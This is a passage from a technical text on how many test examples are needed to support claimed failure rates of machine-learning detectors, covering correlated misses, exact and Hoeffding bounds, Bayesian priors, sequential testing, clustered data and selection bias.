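Other studies of automated driving give reasons to doubt independence. Salay and colleagues use a similar calculation for the stopped vehicle, with at least 14 misses in at most 55 frames. They consider independence appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, since a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) simulated a car that followed another vehicle to a red light. They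 separately varied the share of time in which the car failed to detect the vehicle and the average length of each gap in detection. The length of the gaps mattered much more than the overall frequency of detection.

Pai concedes that the images are correlated and that the misses aren't independent. Pai's main defence is that the sum is used only to set requirements. A team must later verify the detector on real, correlated image sequences against all the requirements, including the limit of 2 in 10,000. Pai also argues that a detector that misses at random lies between a perfect detector and one that always fails, so requirements derived from it describe the tolerable worst case.

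The main defence works if the team tests the limit per sign. The other argument fails, because a detector that misses every image of one sign in ten meets the requirement of 0.1 per image but still fails 500 times as often as allowed. A detector can also break the per-image requirement and be safe. Suppose it misses the first six images of every approach, while the sign is small, and detects the sign in all of the last six. Its miss rate is 0.5, but it confirms every sign. Pai's 0.1 is therefore a reasonable design goal, but meeting it doesn't show that the system meets its safety target.

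To settle this, a team would have to record the 12 images from each of many separate approaches to real signs, run the detector on them, and count each approach with fewer than six detections as a failure. This measures the failure rate per sign whether or not misses are independent. If misses were independent at 0.1 per image, the team should expect 0.05 failures in 1,000 approaches, so even two failures would be strong evidence against independence. To support the limit of 2 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the team would need about 15,000 approaches without a failure.

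### Counting obstacles instead of images

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, derive a target without assuming independence. Their deliberately simple example is a car that drives along a straight road at constant speed and must stop for stationary objects. It may have at most one collision per 100,000 km, or 10⁻⁵ per km. If there is at most one obstacle per 100 km, the car may hit at most 1 obstacle in 1,000:

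0.01 obstacles per km × 0.001 misses per obstacle = 10⁻⁵ collisions per km

Both factors are estimates. To claim the product at 90% confidence, a team could establish each factor at 95%, since the two chances of error add up to at most 10%. The factors can come from different sources, such as road statistics for the number of obstacles and a separate test for the detector. If the car moves to a region with more obstacles, the team has to revise only the first factor, as long as the obstacles and driving conditions are similar.

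The car in this example brakes as soon as the model detects an obstacle within braking range in one image, so it hits the obstacle only if the model misses it in every image. The probability of missing it in every image can't be higher than the probability of missing it in any particular one. A miss rate of 0.001 in the last usable image is therefore enough to meet the target, however closely the misses are related. To show that a car is unsafe, Vaicenavicius and colleagues instead assume that misses are independent, which is the most favourable case they consider realistic. With 12 images and a miss rate of 0.1 in each, the failure rate is 1 in 10 if the misses always coincide and 1 in a trillion if they are independent, so the miss rate per image is a poor guide to the failure rate by itself.

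The same caution would make Pai's requirement much stricter. With a miss rate of p, the network misses an average of 12p images per sign, and a sign fails only if at least seven of its images are missed. At most 12p/7 of signs can therefore fail. At p = 0.1 this is 17%, which is higher than the rate when all 12 images fail together, because the same number of misses in groups of seven would make more signs fail. To guarantee the limit without any assumption about dependence, the network could miss only about 1.2 images in 10,000, roughly a thousandth of 0.124.

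Testing the detector on obstacles saves driving only if the team places the obstacles on a test track or collects images of them elsewhere. For 95% confidence, the test needs about 3,000 obstacles without a miss. Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that it needs about 19,400 if the detector's true miss rate is half the limit and the team wants an 80% chance of passing. At one obstacle per 100 km, meeting even 3,000 in ordinary traffic would take 300,000 km, the same distance as a collision-free road test of the whole claim. If the team uses placed obstacles or collected images instead, it must show that these obstacles are as hard to detect as real ones.

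### How the choice of demand changes the data

An error rate that looks tiny per image can be high per hour. For the stopped vehicle, Salay and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 2.2 crashes in 10 million frames. At ten frames a second, this is about one crash in 126 hours of driving. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes a stopped vehicle at every junction and a crash after any 14 misses. It is equivalent to about one crash in 10,000 junctions.

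The table applies different demands to Pai's braking system and gives the smallest test that could support each limit, assuming that examples are drawn at random and the test has no failures. In the first two rows, every image comes from a different approach.

| Demand | Highest failure rate allowed | Failure-free demands needed at 95% confidence | Images to label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One image, if misses are independent | 0.124 | 23 | 23 |
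| One image, with no assumption about dependence | 0.000117 | about 25,700 | about 25,700 |
| One approach to a sign | 0.0002 | about 15,000 | about 180,000 |
| One flight with two signs | 0.0004 | about 7,500 | about 180,000 |
| One flight hour | 0.0001 | about 30,000 | about 180,000 |

The last three rows describe the same evidence in different units, because 30,000 flight hours contain 7,500 flights and 15,000 approaches. Only the first row requires drastically less data, because it assumes independence. The test in the second row requires fewer labels than a test of whole approaches, but more approaches. It would also reject many safe detectors, including any that often misses distant signs but reliably detects them a moment later.

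If the team defines a demand as one approach, it also knows what to record. Each approach gives the network about 1.2 seconds of video, so only about five hours of images from the 30,000 flight hours need labels.

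## How many test examples a claimed failure rate needs

The 3,000 stop-sign images and the 15,000 approaches for the aircraft braking system come from the same calculation. It gives the smallest test that can support a claimed failure rate, assuming the model has no failures on the test. A team that expects a few failures, or wants a good chance of passing, needs a larger test. The counts below also assume that examples are drawn independently and at random from real use, so several images from one approach provide less evidence than the same number of independently drawn images.

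### Tests without failures

Let p be the target rate and n the number of test examples. Let α be 1 minus the confidence level, so α is 0.05 at 95% confidence.

A detector that misses exactly a share p of signs finds any one sign with probability 1 − p. It finds n independent signs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and a worse detector does so even less often. A clean test therefore supports the claim if

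(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

For a target of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995 images.

| Target rate | Failure-free examples at 95% confidence | Failure-free examples at 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
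| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The rule of three is a shortcut for the 95% column. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, after n examples without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this kind of bound in 1983. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

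A few clean runs are weak evidence of a low failure rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets a software agent act without human approval after ten clean runs, a number chosen rather than derived. At 95% confidence, ten clean runs rule out only failure rates above 26%.

No statistical method can reduce these counts without further assumptions. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection by laser scanner, gives the formula as a lower limit on the number of examples for any test that is valid whatever the distribution of the results and in which fewer failures never weaken the evidence. A model with a failure rate slightly above the target p has a probability close to (1 − p)ⁿ of producing n results without a failure. If fewer failure-free results than the formula requires were enough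 to pass, such a model would pass more than 5% of the time.

### Tests that allow failures

If the detector misses some signs, the team can still calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The standard exact method is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For k failures in n examples, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

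where the sum runs over i from 0 to k. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true rate is p. Any rate above the solution would make so good a result less likely than α. With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ is left, which is the formula for a clean test.

The solution to the equation is a quantile of the beta distribution, which the spreadsheet function BETA.INV(1 − α, k + 1, n − k) returns. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) uses this bound to decide when a simple model may stand in for a complex one. With no failures in 300 cases, the paper gets an upper bound of 0.76% at 90% confidence. The same result gives 0.99% at 95% confidence.

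A model's measured failure rate can be below the limit and still not support the claim that its true rate is. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested control software for simulated robots and vehicles against a limit of 5% failures. One version failed in 4.6% of 10,000 runs, but they rejected it because the upper confidence bound on its failure rate was 5.1%. They used a stricter confidence level than usual for each test because they wanted 90% confidence in the results for all nine noise settings at once.

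To plan a test, the team chooses the target failure rate p, the confidence level and the number of failures it will allow, then solves for the number of examples, n. At 95% confidence, n is about 3.0/p for no failures, 4.7/p for one, 6.3/p for two and 7.8/p for three. At 99%, the numerators are 4.6, 6.6, 8.4 and 10.0. For the stop-sign claim, allowing one miss raises the number of images needed from 2,995 to 4,742.

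The team has to choose the number of allowed failures before the test. Suppose it plans to test 2,995 images and allow no misses, but the detector misses one. The team can't then add 1,747 images and apply the one-miss limit as if that had been the plan, because the detector would get two chances to pass. The team can make a weaker claim from the images it already has, since one miss in 2,995 gives an upper bound on the miss rate of about 1.6 in 1,000.

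### The chance that a good model passes

The confidence level limits only the chance that a bad model passes, and a good model usually fails the smallest possible test. If a detector misses 1 sign in 2,000, half the rate that the stop-sign claim allows, it finds all 2,995 signs, and so passes, with probability 0.9995²⁹⁹⁵, or about 22%. For an 80% chance of passing, it could miss only about 1 sign in 13,400, which is 13 times better than the claim requires.

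Allowing some failures in a correspondingly larger test improves the odds. In every row of the table, a detector that misses exactly 1 sign in 1,000 passes at most 5% of the time.

| Misses allowed | Images needed | Chance of passing at half the target rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of the target rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
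| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 99% |
| 12 | 19,439 | 82% | over 99.9% |

The last row shows why Vaicenavicius and colleagues give about 19,400 obstacles for an 80% chance of passing. Allowing 11 misses leaves the chance just under 80%, so the test must allow at least 12. At 99% confidence, they calculate 31,839 obstacles.

A team can choose its test size from the two risks in this way:

1. Set the target rate and the confidence level, which together limit the risk of passing a bad model.
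2. Estimate the model's true failure rate from the developers' internal tests. It is safer to assume a somewhat higher rate, since the developers have probably tuned the model on those data.
3. Decide how large a risk of failing the test is tolerable if that estimate is right. A common choice is 20%.
4. For zero allowed failures, then one, then two and so on, find the n that the Clopper–Pearson bound requires and the chance that the model passes. Stop at the first n for which that chance is high enough.

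If internal tests suggest that the detector misses 1 sign in 10,000, the procedure stops at 4,742 images with one miss allowed. If they suggest 1 in 2,000, it stops at 19,439 images. The extra images cost money, but so does a failed test, which can mean collecting a whole new set of images and delaying the release.

The required test size rises steeply as the model's true failure rate approaches the target. If the true rate is three quarters of the target, the stop-sign test needs roughly 90,000 images for an 80% chance of passing. At nine tenths, it needs roughly 600,000. The size varies inversely with the square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap makes the test about four times as large. When a model only just meets the target, improving it is often cheaper for the developer than running a test large enough to show that it does.

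The stop-sign test of Kläs and colleagues uses 100,000 images and allows fewer than 149 misses. This is many more images than the minimum, since 4,601 without a miss would be enough for their target of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence. In 100,000 images, a detector exactly at the target would miss 200 signs on average, and chance would typically move that number by about 14 in either direction. It would miss 148 or fewer in less than one in 10,000 tests. The exact Clopper–Pearson limit is 149 misses, one more than they allow.

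A good detector is much more likely to pass the larger test. One that misses 1.2 signs in 1,000 would pass the 100,000-image test more than 99% of the time, but the 4,601-image test only about 0.4% of the time. Kläs and colleagues lower the limit to about 0.0015 to allow for cars that leave the intended conditions, which reduces the permitted number of misses in 100,000 images to about 106.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality gives larger numbers

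Pai calculates the test size for the aircraft braking system with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent results is likely to be from its true value. For a failure rate, it states that

P(|measured rate − true rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

where ε is the tolerance. If the probability on the right must be no more than δ, then

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The limit is 0.124 for the true miss rate and 0.1 for the measured one. Pai's tolerance is half the difference, 0.012. With δ = 0.001, the formula gives 7.601 / 0.000288, or 26,393 images.

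The inequality holds for any results between 0 and 1, so the formula has to cover the case in which they vary most. For yes-or-no results with failure rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when half the results are failures. At Pai's limit of p = 0.124, the variance is only 0.109.

Exact binomial calculations give smaller minimum sample sizes than Hoeffding's formula. *Exact Computation of Minimum Sample Size for Estimation of Binomial Parameters* (Chen, 2007) lists the minimum for a range of tolerances. For a tolerance of 0.01 and an error probability of 0.001, it is 27,101 examples if nothing is known about the failure rate, compared with about 38,000 from Hoeffding's formula. Since the minimum varies inversely with the square of the tolerance, Chen's figure implies about 18,800 images for Pai's tolerance of 0.012. If the true rate were known to be at most 0.124,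 about 8,200 would be enough.

Pai's safety requirement needs even fewer, because the team only has to show that the true miss rate is no higher than 0.124. It doesn't matter if the measured rate is far above the true one. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.124 would miss at most 175 of 1,750 independent images only about once in 1,000 tests, so that result would support the limit at 99.9% confidence. A detector with a true rate of 0.1 would pass only about half the time, but one with a rate of 0.08 would almost always pass.

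The difference is far greater for rare failures. Suppose a team used Hoeffding's inequality for the stop-sign claim and the detector missed nothing. The measured rate would be 0, so the tolerance would have to be 0.001. The claim needs only an upper bound, so 1/δ replaces 2/δ in the formula, and n is ln 20 / (2 × 0.001²), or about 1.5 million. The exact formula gives 2,995. At a failure rate of 0.001, the variance is about 0.001, but Hoeffding's formula allows for a variance 250 times as large. The exact count grows with 1/p and Hoeffding's with 1/p², so Hoeffding's count is 500 times the exact one at a target of 1 in 1,000 and 5,000 times at 1 in 10,000.

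Hoeffding's inequality is useful when results are not simply pass or fail, because the binomial formula doesn't apply to them. GS and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson for failures and Hoeffding for the average reward, a score for how well the software did its task. Even for rewards, Hoeffding's bound can be too loose to help. In one setting, the average reward over 10,000 runs was about 26, but the lower bound was about −274, because the bound depends on the range of possible rewards, which was very wide.

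There is little reason to plan a test for a yes-or-no failure with Hoeffding's inequality. The formula is simple and the resulting test is safe, but the test can use hundreds of times as many examples as necessary.

### Counting only the relevant cases

In these formulas, n includes only examples on which the model could fail in the way the claim describes. For missed stop signs, these are images that contain a stop sign. If 1 road image in 1,000 contains one, a team has to collect an average of about 3 million images to find 3,000 with stop signs. To be about 96% sure of finding 3,000, the team would need 3.1 million.

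A test on random road images would be almost meaningless without this distinction. Software that never reported a stop sign would have an error rate of 1 in 1,000 over all images, because only 1 in 1,000 contains a sign. A test of 3,000 random images would contain about three signs, and about 5% of the time it would contain none, so the software would make no errors.

The mix of test cases also distorts an overall accuracy figure. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a test of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With four cats to every three dogs, the mix Wiesbrock assumes for Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Separate rates for cats and dogs don't depend on the mix, which is a good reason to state a separate safety claim for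 each kind of case.

Checking 3 million images by hand is slow, so teams use a filter to find the relevant ones. The filter must not overlook the same signs as the detector. Suppose the filter is a second vision model that overlooks 1 sign in 100, mostly faded ones, and the detector misses half of those. The detector could then score perfectly on the filtered images while missing at least 5 signs in 1,000 on the road. A map of sign locations is a better filter because it doesn't depend on what the sign looks like, though it may be out of date. The team can also check a random sample of the images the filter rejected.

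Images without stop signs are easy to find for a test, but they are so common in real use that even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. In a million road images with 1,000 stop signs, a rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 999 false alarms, about one for every real sign. If at most about 1 in 100 reported signs may be false, the false-alarm rate has to be around 1 in 100,000, and the smallest test that could support that claim needs about 300,000 images without signs.

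### Bayesian bounds

To calculate the probability that the claim is true, a Bayesian analyst has to choose a prior, a probability distribution describing what is known about the failure rate before the test. Analysts often choose a beta distribution because it is easy to update. If the prior is Beta(a, b), then after k failures in n examples the updated distribution is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The numbers a and b work much like counts of failures and successes from an earlier test.

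The choice of prior can change the required number of examples by a factor of three. For a 95% probability that the miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000, after a test without misses:

- The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The test needs 2,994 images, one fewer than the exact formula.
- The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another common default and gives more weight to very low and very high rates. The test needs about 1,920 images.
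- An engineer might count 2,000 clean results from an earlier version as if they came from this one, which gives the prior Beta(1, 2001). The test needs 994 images.

The third analysis is sound only if the earlier results apply to the new version. Readers can judge whether they do only if the claim states the prior and the reasons for it. The uniform prior is quite pessimistic here, even though it sounds neutral, because it assigns a probability of only 1 in 1,000 to the detector meeting the target before the test begins.

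A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that the next example will be a failure. With a uniform prior, this probability is 1/(n + 2) after n clean examples. After the ten clean runs in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, it is 1 in 12, or 8.3%. This is much lower than the 26% upper bound because it averages over all the failure rates the agent might have.

Kaur measures evidence without choosing a full prior, by comparing two possible failure rates. The test should multiply the odds between the two rates by the ratio of the result's probabilities under each. For rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 138 examples without a failure double the odds in favour of the lower rate, and 458 multiply them by ten. A clean stop-sign test is weak evidence for distinguishing between detectors that are close to the target. After 2,995 images without a miss, the odds that the miss rate is 1 in 2,000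 rather than 1 in 1,000 have risen only by a factor of 4.5.

### Tests that may stop early

Labelling is expensive, so a team may want to check the results as they come in and stop as soon as they are good enough. But the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid only for a test whose size doesn't depend on the results. Suppose the team stops at 2,995 images if the detector has missed no signs, at 4,742 if it has missed one, at 6,294 if it has missed two, and at 7,752 if it has missed three. A detector that misses exactly 1 sign in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing at the first check, but its chance of having passed rises to about 7.6% by the second and about 11% by the fourth. If the team keeps adding images indefinitely, the detector will eventually pass.

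Starting again after each failure causes the same problem. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* requires 29 clean runs in a row for a limit of 10% failures, and every failure resets the count. An agent that fails in exactly 1 run in 10 will eventually pass, after 202 runs on average. Under this rule, a detector that misses 2 signs in 1,000 would also eventually pass the stop-sign test, after about 200,000 images on average.

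If the team wants only a few checks, it can divide the 5% risk among them in advance. With two checks at 2.5% each, the detector passes if it misses none of the first 3,688 images, or at most one of the first 5,570 or so.

For unlimited checking, the team needs a bound that is valid at every possible stopping time, which statisticians call "anytime-valid". One way to get it is to imagine a gambler who bets against the statement that the detector misses at least 1 sign in 1,000. The gambler starts with 1 euro. Each time the detector finds a sign, the money grows by a factor of 0.9995/0.999, or about 1.0005. Each time it misses one, the money is halved. If the detector misses exactly 1 in 1,000, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average:

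0.999 × (0.9995/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.5 = 1

If the detector is worse, the gambler loses on average. In a game with no average gain, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the total after every image, stop as soon as it reaches 20 euros, and claim 95% confidence.

If the detector misses no signs, this test takes 5,987 images, twice as many as the fixed test. Each miss adds about 1,386 images but no longer ends the test. A detector that misses 1 sign in 2,000 is certain to pass eventually, after about 19,500 images on average. It had an 82% chance of passing a fixed test of about that size. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses anytime-valid bounds to test ordinary software and also finds that they increase the number of tests by only a small factor.

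*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses the same betting idea to bound the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure the testers have not seen before. A developer can check this bound after every test and release the system once it is low enough. It does not limit the overall failure rate, because a familiar failure no longer counts as new, however often it happens. Li and colleagues assume that developers can fix known failures or plan for them. For the stop-sign claim, a detector that kept missing faded signs would soon have a low rate of new failures but might still miss far more than 1 sign in 1,000.

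A team may always stop a test early and declare that the model failed, since this can't help a bad model pass. In the test that allows 12 misses in 19,439 images, the model fails at the 13th miss. A detector that misses 2 signs in 1,000 reaches that point after about 6,500 images on average, so stopping there saves two thirds of the labels.

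## When test examples count for less than their number

The count of 2,995 images for the stop-sign claim assumes that each image is an independent, random draw from real use, that its label is correct, and that nobody has used it to choose or improve the detector. Test sets often violate at least one of these assumptions. A larger set sometimes compensates for the violation, but sometimes it only makes a wrong estimate more precise.

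### Similar examples from one drive, patient or site

Misses tend to cluster within a drive, as well as within one approach to a sign, because all the frames from a drive share the same weather, roads and dirt on the windscreen. Some causes of error persist from frame to frame more than others. Salay and colleagues treat position errors caused by rain as independent between frames, but if the surface of an oncoming car reflects poorly, the error recurs in every frame.

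When a test set consists of groups of similar examples, its effective sample size is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

- n is the total number of examples.
- m is the number of examples in each group.
- ρ is the correlation between the results on two examples from the same group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the model always fails on both or neither. It is also the share of the variation in results that lies between groups, which is how analysts usually estimate it.

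Suppose a team has 30,000 frames with stop signs, 100 from each of 300 drives, and the correlation ρ between test results on frames from the same drive is 0.5. Dividing 30,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5, gives about 594, so the frames provide about as much information as 594 independent ones.

A group of examples with correlation ρ never counts as more than 1/ρ independent examples, however large the group is. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which studies comparisons of AI answers by human judges, shows that the number of judgments needed grows without bound as the desired effective size approaches this limit. At a correlation of 0.5, the frames from one drive count as at most two independent frames. The table gives the effective sample size for 300 drives.

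| Frames per drive | Frames to label | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 2,752 | 1,579 | 545 | 330 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 15,075 | 2,752 | 594 | 333 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 27,298 | 2,973 | 599 | 333 |

If frames from the same drive have a correlation of 0.5, labelling every tenth frame saves 90% of the work and loses only 8% of the information. Labelling ten times as many frames per drive adds the equivalent of five independent frames, so the money is better spent on more drives.

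Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. If 10,000 X-rays come from three hospitals and ρ is 0.01, they provide about as much information as 290 independent X-rays for a claim about hospitals in general. For a claim about only those three hospitals, differences between the hospitals don't reduce the effective sample size, but including several X-rays of the same patient still does.

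Measured correlations vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests how well language models recommend industrial maintenance, using about 5,000 questions built from rules, with around 45 questions per rule. The average correlation within a rule was about 0.9, so the questions count as only 127 to 133 independent ones. Accounting for this raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation of 0.74 for school maths problems made from the same template. For programming tasks from the same software project, the correlation was only 0.037, but a test of 40 tasks from two projects still counted as only about 26 randomly chosen tasks.

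### What a clean test supports when frames are similar

If the detector finds the sign in all 30,000 frames, the team might apply the rule of three to the effective sample size of 594 and claim a miss rate of at most 0.5%. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, because the formula for effective sample size describes the variance of an average, not the probability of seeing no misses. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which assumes that each drive has its own failure rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution.

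With a correlation of 0.5, the beta-binomial model gives an upper bound of about 0.19%, much lower than 0.5%. But this figure depends on the assumed distribution. Suppose the detector misses about half the signs on a few drives and none on the others. The correlation is again about 0.5, but the upper bound is now 0.5%. A clean test can't show which distribution is right, because it has no failures to compare.

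The team can avoid the choice by counting drives. If 300 independent drives contain no miss, then at 95% confidence at most 1% of drives contain one. Even if the detector missed every sign on those drives, the miss rate per frame would still be at most 1%. To support a rate of 1 in 1,000 this way, the team needs 2,995 drives, though it can label just a few frames from each if the claim is about frames. This is the most cautious of the three methods, and the team should probably use it if it has to defend the safety claim against objections about correlations.

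When a test contains failures, dependence is easy to see. Thirty misses spread at random over 300 drives would fall on about 29 different drives. If they all fall on two drives, the frames are far from independent. If the test has no failures, the team has to estimate the correlation from other data, such as the developers' internal tests or tests of an earlier version of the model.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study tests that run one after another. Their model has two numbers, the failure rate x and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. The probability of n results without a failure is

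(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If x is 1 in 1,000 and the results are independent, a detector has a 5% chance of passing the clean test of 2,995 images. If λ is 0.9, so that misses come in runs of ten on average, the chance rises to 74%, and the team needs about 29,900 images to lower it to 5%. If λ is 1, the detector either always fails or never does, so clean results don't help, however many there are.

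Salako and Zhao then consider an assessor who gives some probability, such as 5%, to positively correlated results and knows nothing more about them. They calculate the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs. As clean tests accumulate, this confidence first rises but eventually falls towards zero, because the longer the clean run, the better it fits with tests that can't reveal failures, perhaps because the cases are too easy or the method for checking answers is wrong. The result depends on letting λ be as high as 1. A team has good reason to rule that out if it picks images at random from thousands of separate drives, but not if it replays one long recording.

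### Splitting and resampling by group

Grouped data also affect how a team should split its examples into training and test sets. All frames from one drive should go into the same set, and so should all scans of one patient. If the team splits the frames at random, the test set will contain near-copies of training frames, and the detector will look better than it is.

Which group to keep together isn't always obvious. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* compares dividing nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, by frame with dividing it by scene. Labelled frames are half a second apart, and a scene lasts about 20 seconds. Even scenes may not be independent, since several can come from one continuous recording with the same vehicle, day and weather. Qiu first divided maths templates at random within each difficulty level, but later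 found that nearly all the original questions in one part also had a template in the other, at a different level. Dividing by original question fixed this.

For a model that makes some errors, the team can calculate a margin of error by resampling whole groups. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this for 6,019 nuScenes frames from 150 scenes. Each repetition draws 150 scenes at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the evaluated frames from each drawn scene, and recalculates the result. The middle 95% of the results from 2,000 repetitions give the margin of error. For a similar purpose, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the clustered standard error, a formula that counts each group as one example if its results always agree and equals the ordinary standard error if they are unrelated.

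Both methods need many groups. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from only ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time, and resampling by template raised this to 85%. For 40 programming tasks from two projects, intervals from resampling by project contained the true score 53% of the time. For tasks from a single project they never did, because there was only one group to resample. Widening the ordinary intervals using a correlation measured on other data raised coverage in these cases to between 93% and 98%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated small tests with grouped questions and found that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

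Resampling is useless when none of the drives contains a miss, because no resample will contain one either and the interval will run from zero to zero. The team then has to count drives instead of examples.

### Test sets that differ from real use

Dependence between examples makes a result less precise, but a biased choice of examples shifts it in one direction. Photographers usually take pictures in good weather, and web searches tend to return clear pictures. If such images are easier for the detector, its measured miss rate will be too low.

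Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact identity for this error:

measured rate − true rate = c × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

- c is the correlation, across every input the model could meet, between being in the test set and making the model fail. Using correct answers instead of failures only changes its sign.
- f is the share of all possible inputs that the test set contains.
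- σ is the standard deviation of the results. For a true failure rate p, it is √(p(1 − p)).

The identity follows from algebra, so it holds however the examples were chosen. In a random sample, c is close to zero, typically about 1 divided by the square root of the population size. This cancels the effect of a small f, which is why a small random sample can describe a huge population.

The effective sample size is the size of a random sample that would have the same typical error, which is about f / ((1 − f)c²). Meng applied this to polls before the 2016 American presidential election, using survey data to estimate a correlation c of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. If polls had reached 1% of eligible voters (f = 0.01), or about 2.3 million people, they would have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched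 Poll* (2026) repeated the analysis for the 2024 election and again found that effective sample size fell by more than 99% in the biggest states.

This effective sample size measures something different from the one for grouped frames. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the usual measure from survey research reflects only lost precision, while Meng's also includes selection bias. A team that reports an "effective sample size" should say which one it means.

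Suppose a stop-sign detector misses 2 signs in 1,000, and selection bias makes those signs half as likely as others to get into the test set. The measured miss rate is then about 1 in 1,000, whether the team collects a million images or a billion. By Meng's formula, either set estimates the true miss rate about as accurately as 2,000 random images would.

### Can more images repair a biased test set?

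Goldman and Tsotsos use Meng's identity to argue that a test set of selected images cannot establish a model's true failure rate. The identity would give that rate if we knew the correlation between an image being selected and the model failing on it, but nobody can calculate this correlation from the test set, because every image in it was selected. Goldman and Tsotsos therefore use the mathematical limit on how large the correlation can be. The number of images then cancels out, and the typical error may be as large as σ, the standard deviation of the model's right-or-wrong results, which is 50 percentage points for a model that is right half the time.

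That bound describes the worst case. For a model that is right half the time, the error reaches 50 points only if the test set contains only images the model gets right or only images it gets wrong. The bound shows that the identity alone offers no guarantee, but it isn't evidence that actual test sets come close to an error that large.

Goldman and Tsotsos also give an example with a correlation of 0.1, which social scientists consider small. With half of all possible images, the typical error is up to 5 percentage points, the same as for a random sample of 100. They conclude that a team would need 5 × 10¹⁹ images from a population of 10²⁰ to get within 5 points.

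A correlation of 0.1 is impossible when the sample is a very small fraction of the population, so this conclusion doesn't follow. Meng calculates that if 1% of a population responds and opinion is evenly split, the correlation can be at most 0.1005. For a billion images out of 10²⁰, the limit is about 0.000003. Putting 0.1 into the formula for that sample gives a typical error of about 1.6 million percentage points. Even if the test set includes half the population, 0.1 is impossible for a detector that misses 1 sign in 1,000. The limit there is about 0.03, reached when the test set contains all of the missed signs or none of them.

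The correlation is also an awkward measure of how well a team collects images, because it can change when the sampling doesn't. *Big data, big problems* (2021) makes this point in reply to a study that used Meng's identity to criticise large vaccination surveys. In the stop-sign example, the correlation shrinks if the team collects fewer images or the detector improves, even though missed signs remain half as likely to be included. The reply adds that a biased survey can still be good for other purposes, such as following trends. Similarly, a biased test set may show that a new detector is better than the old one without showing how often either fails.

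More images alone don't remove the bias, as Goldman and Tsotsos point out, but they do help if the team can limit the bias by other means. If the team can show that missed signs are at least half as likely as other signs to be in the test set, the true miss rate is at most about twice the rate in the set. A test of about 6,000 images with no misses then supports the claim of 1 in 1,000. If missed signs might be only a tenth as likely to be included, the test needs about 30,000 images. Such a limit is hard to show because the team doesn't know which signs the detector misses.

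### Random sampling and weighting

The best remedy is to sample from real use. A manufacturer could have its cars save images at random moments, then label every stop sign in them. This works if every demand has a known chance of being recorded and if recordings don't go missing for reasons related to the model's failures. A camera that stops saving images when it gets wet would leave out some of the most difficult images.

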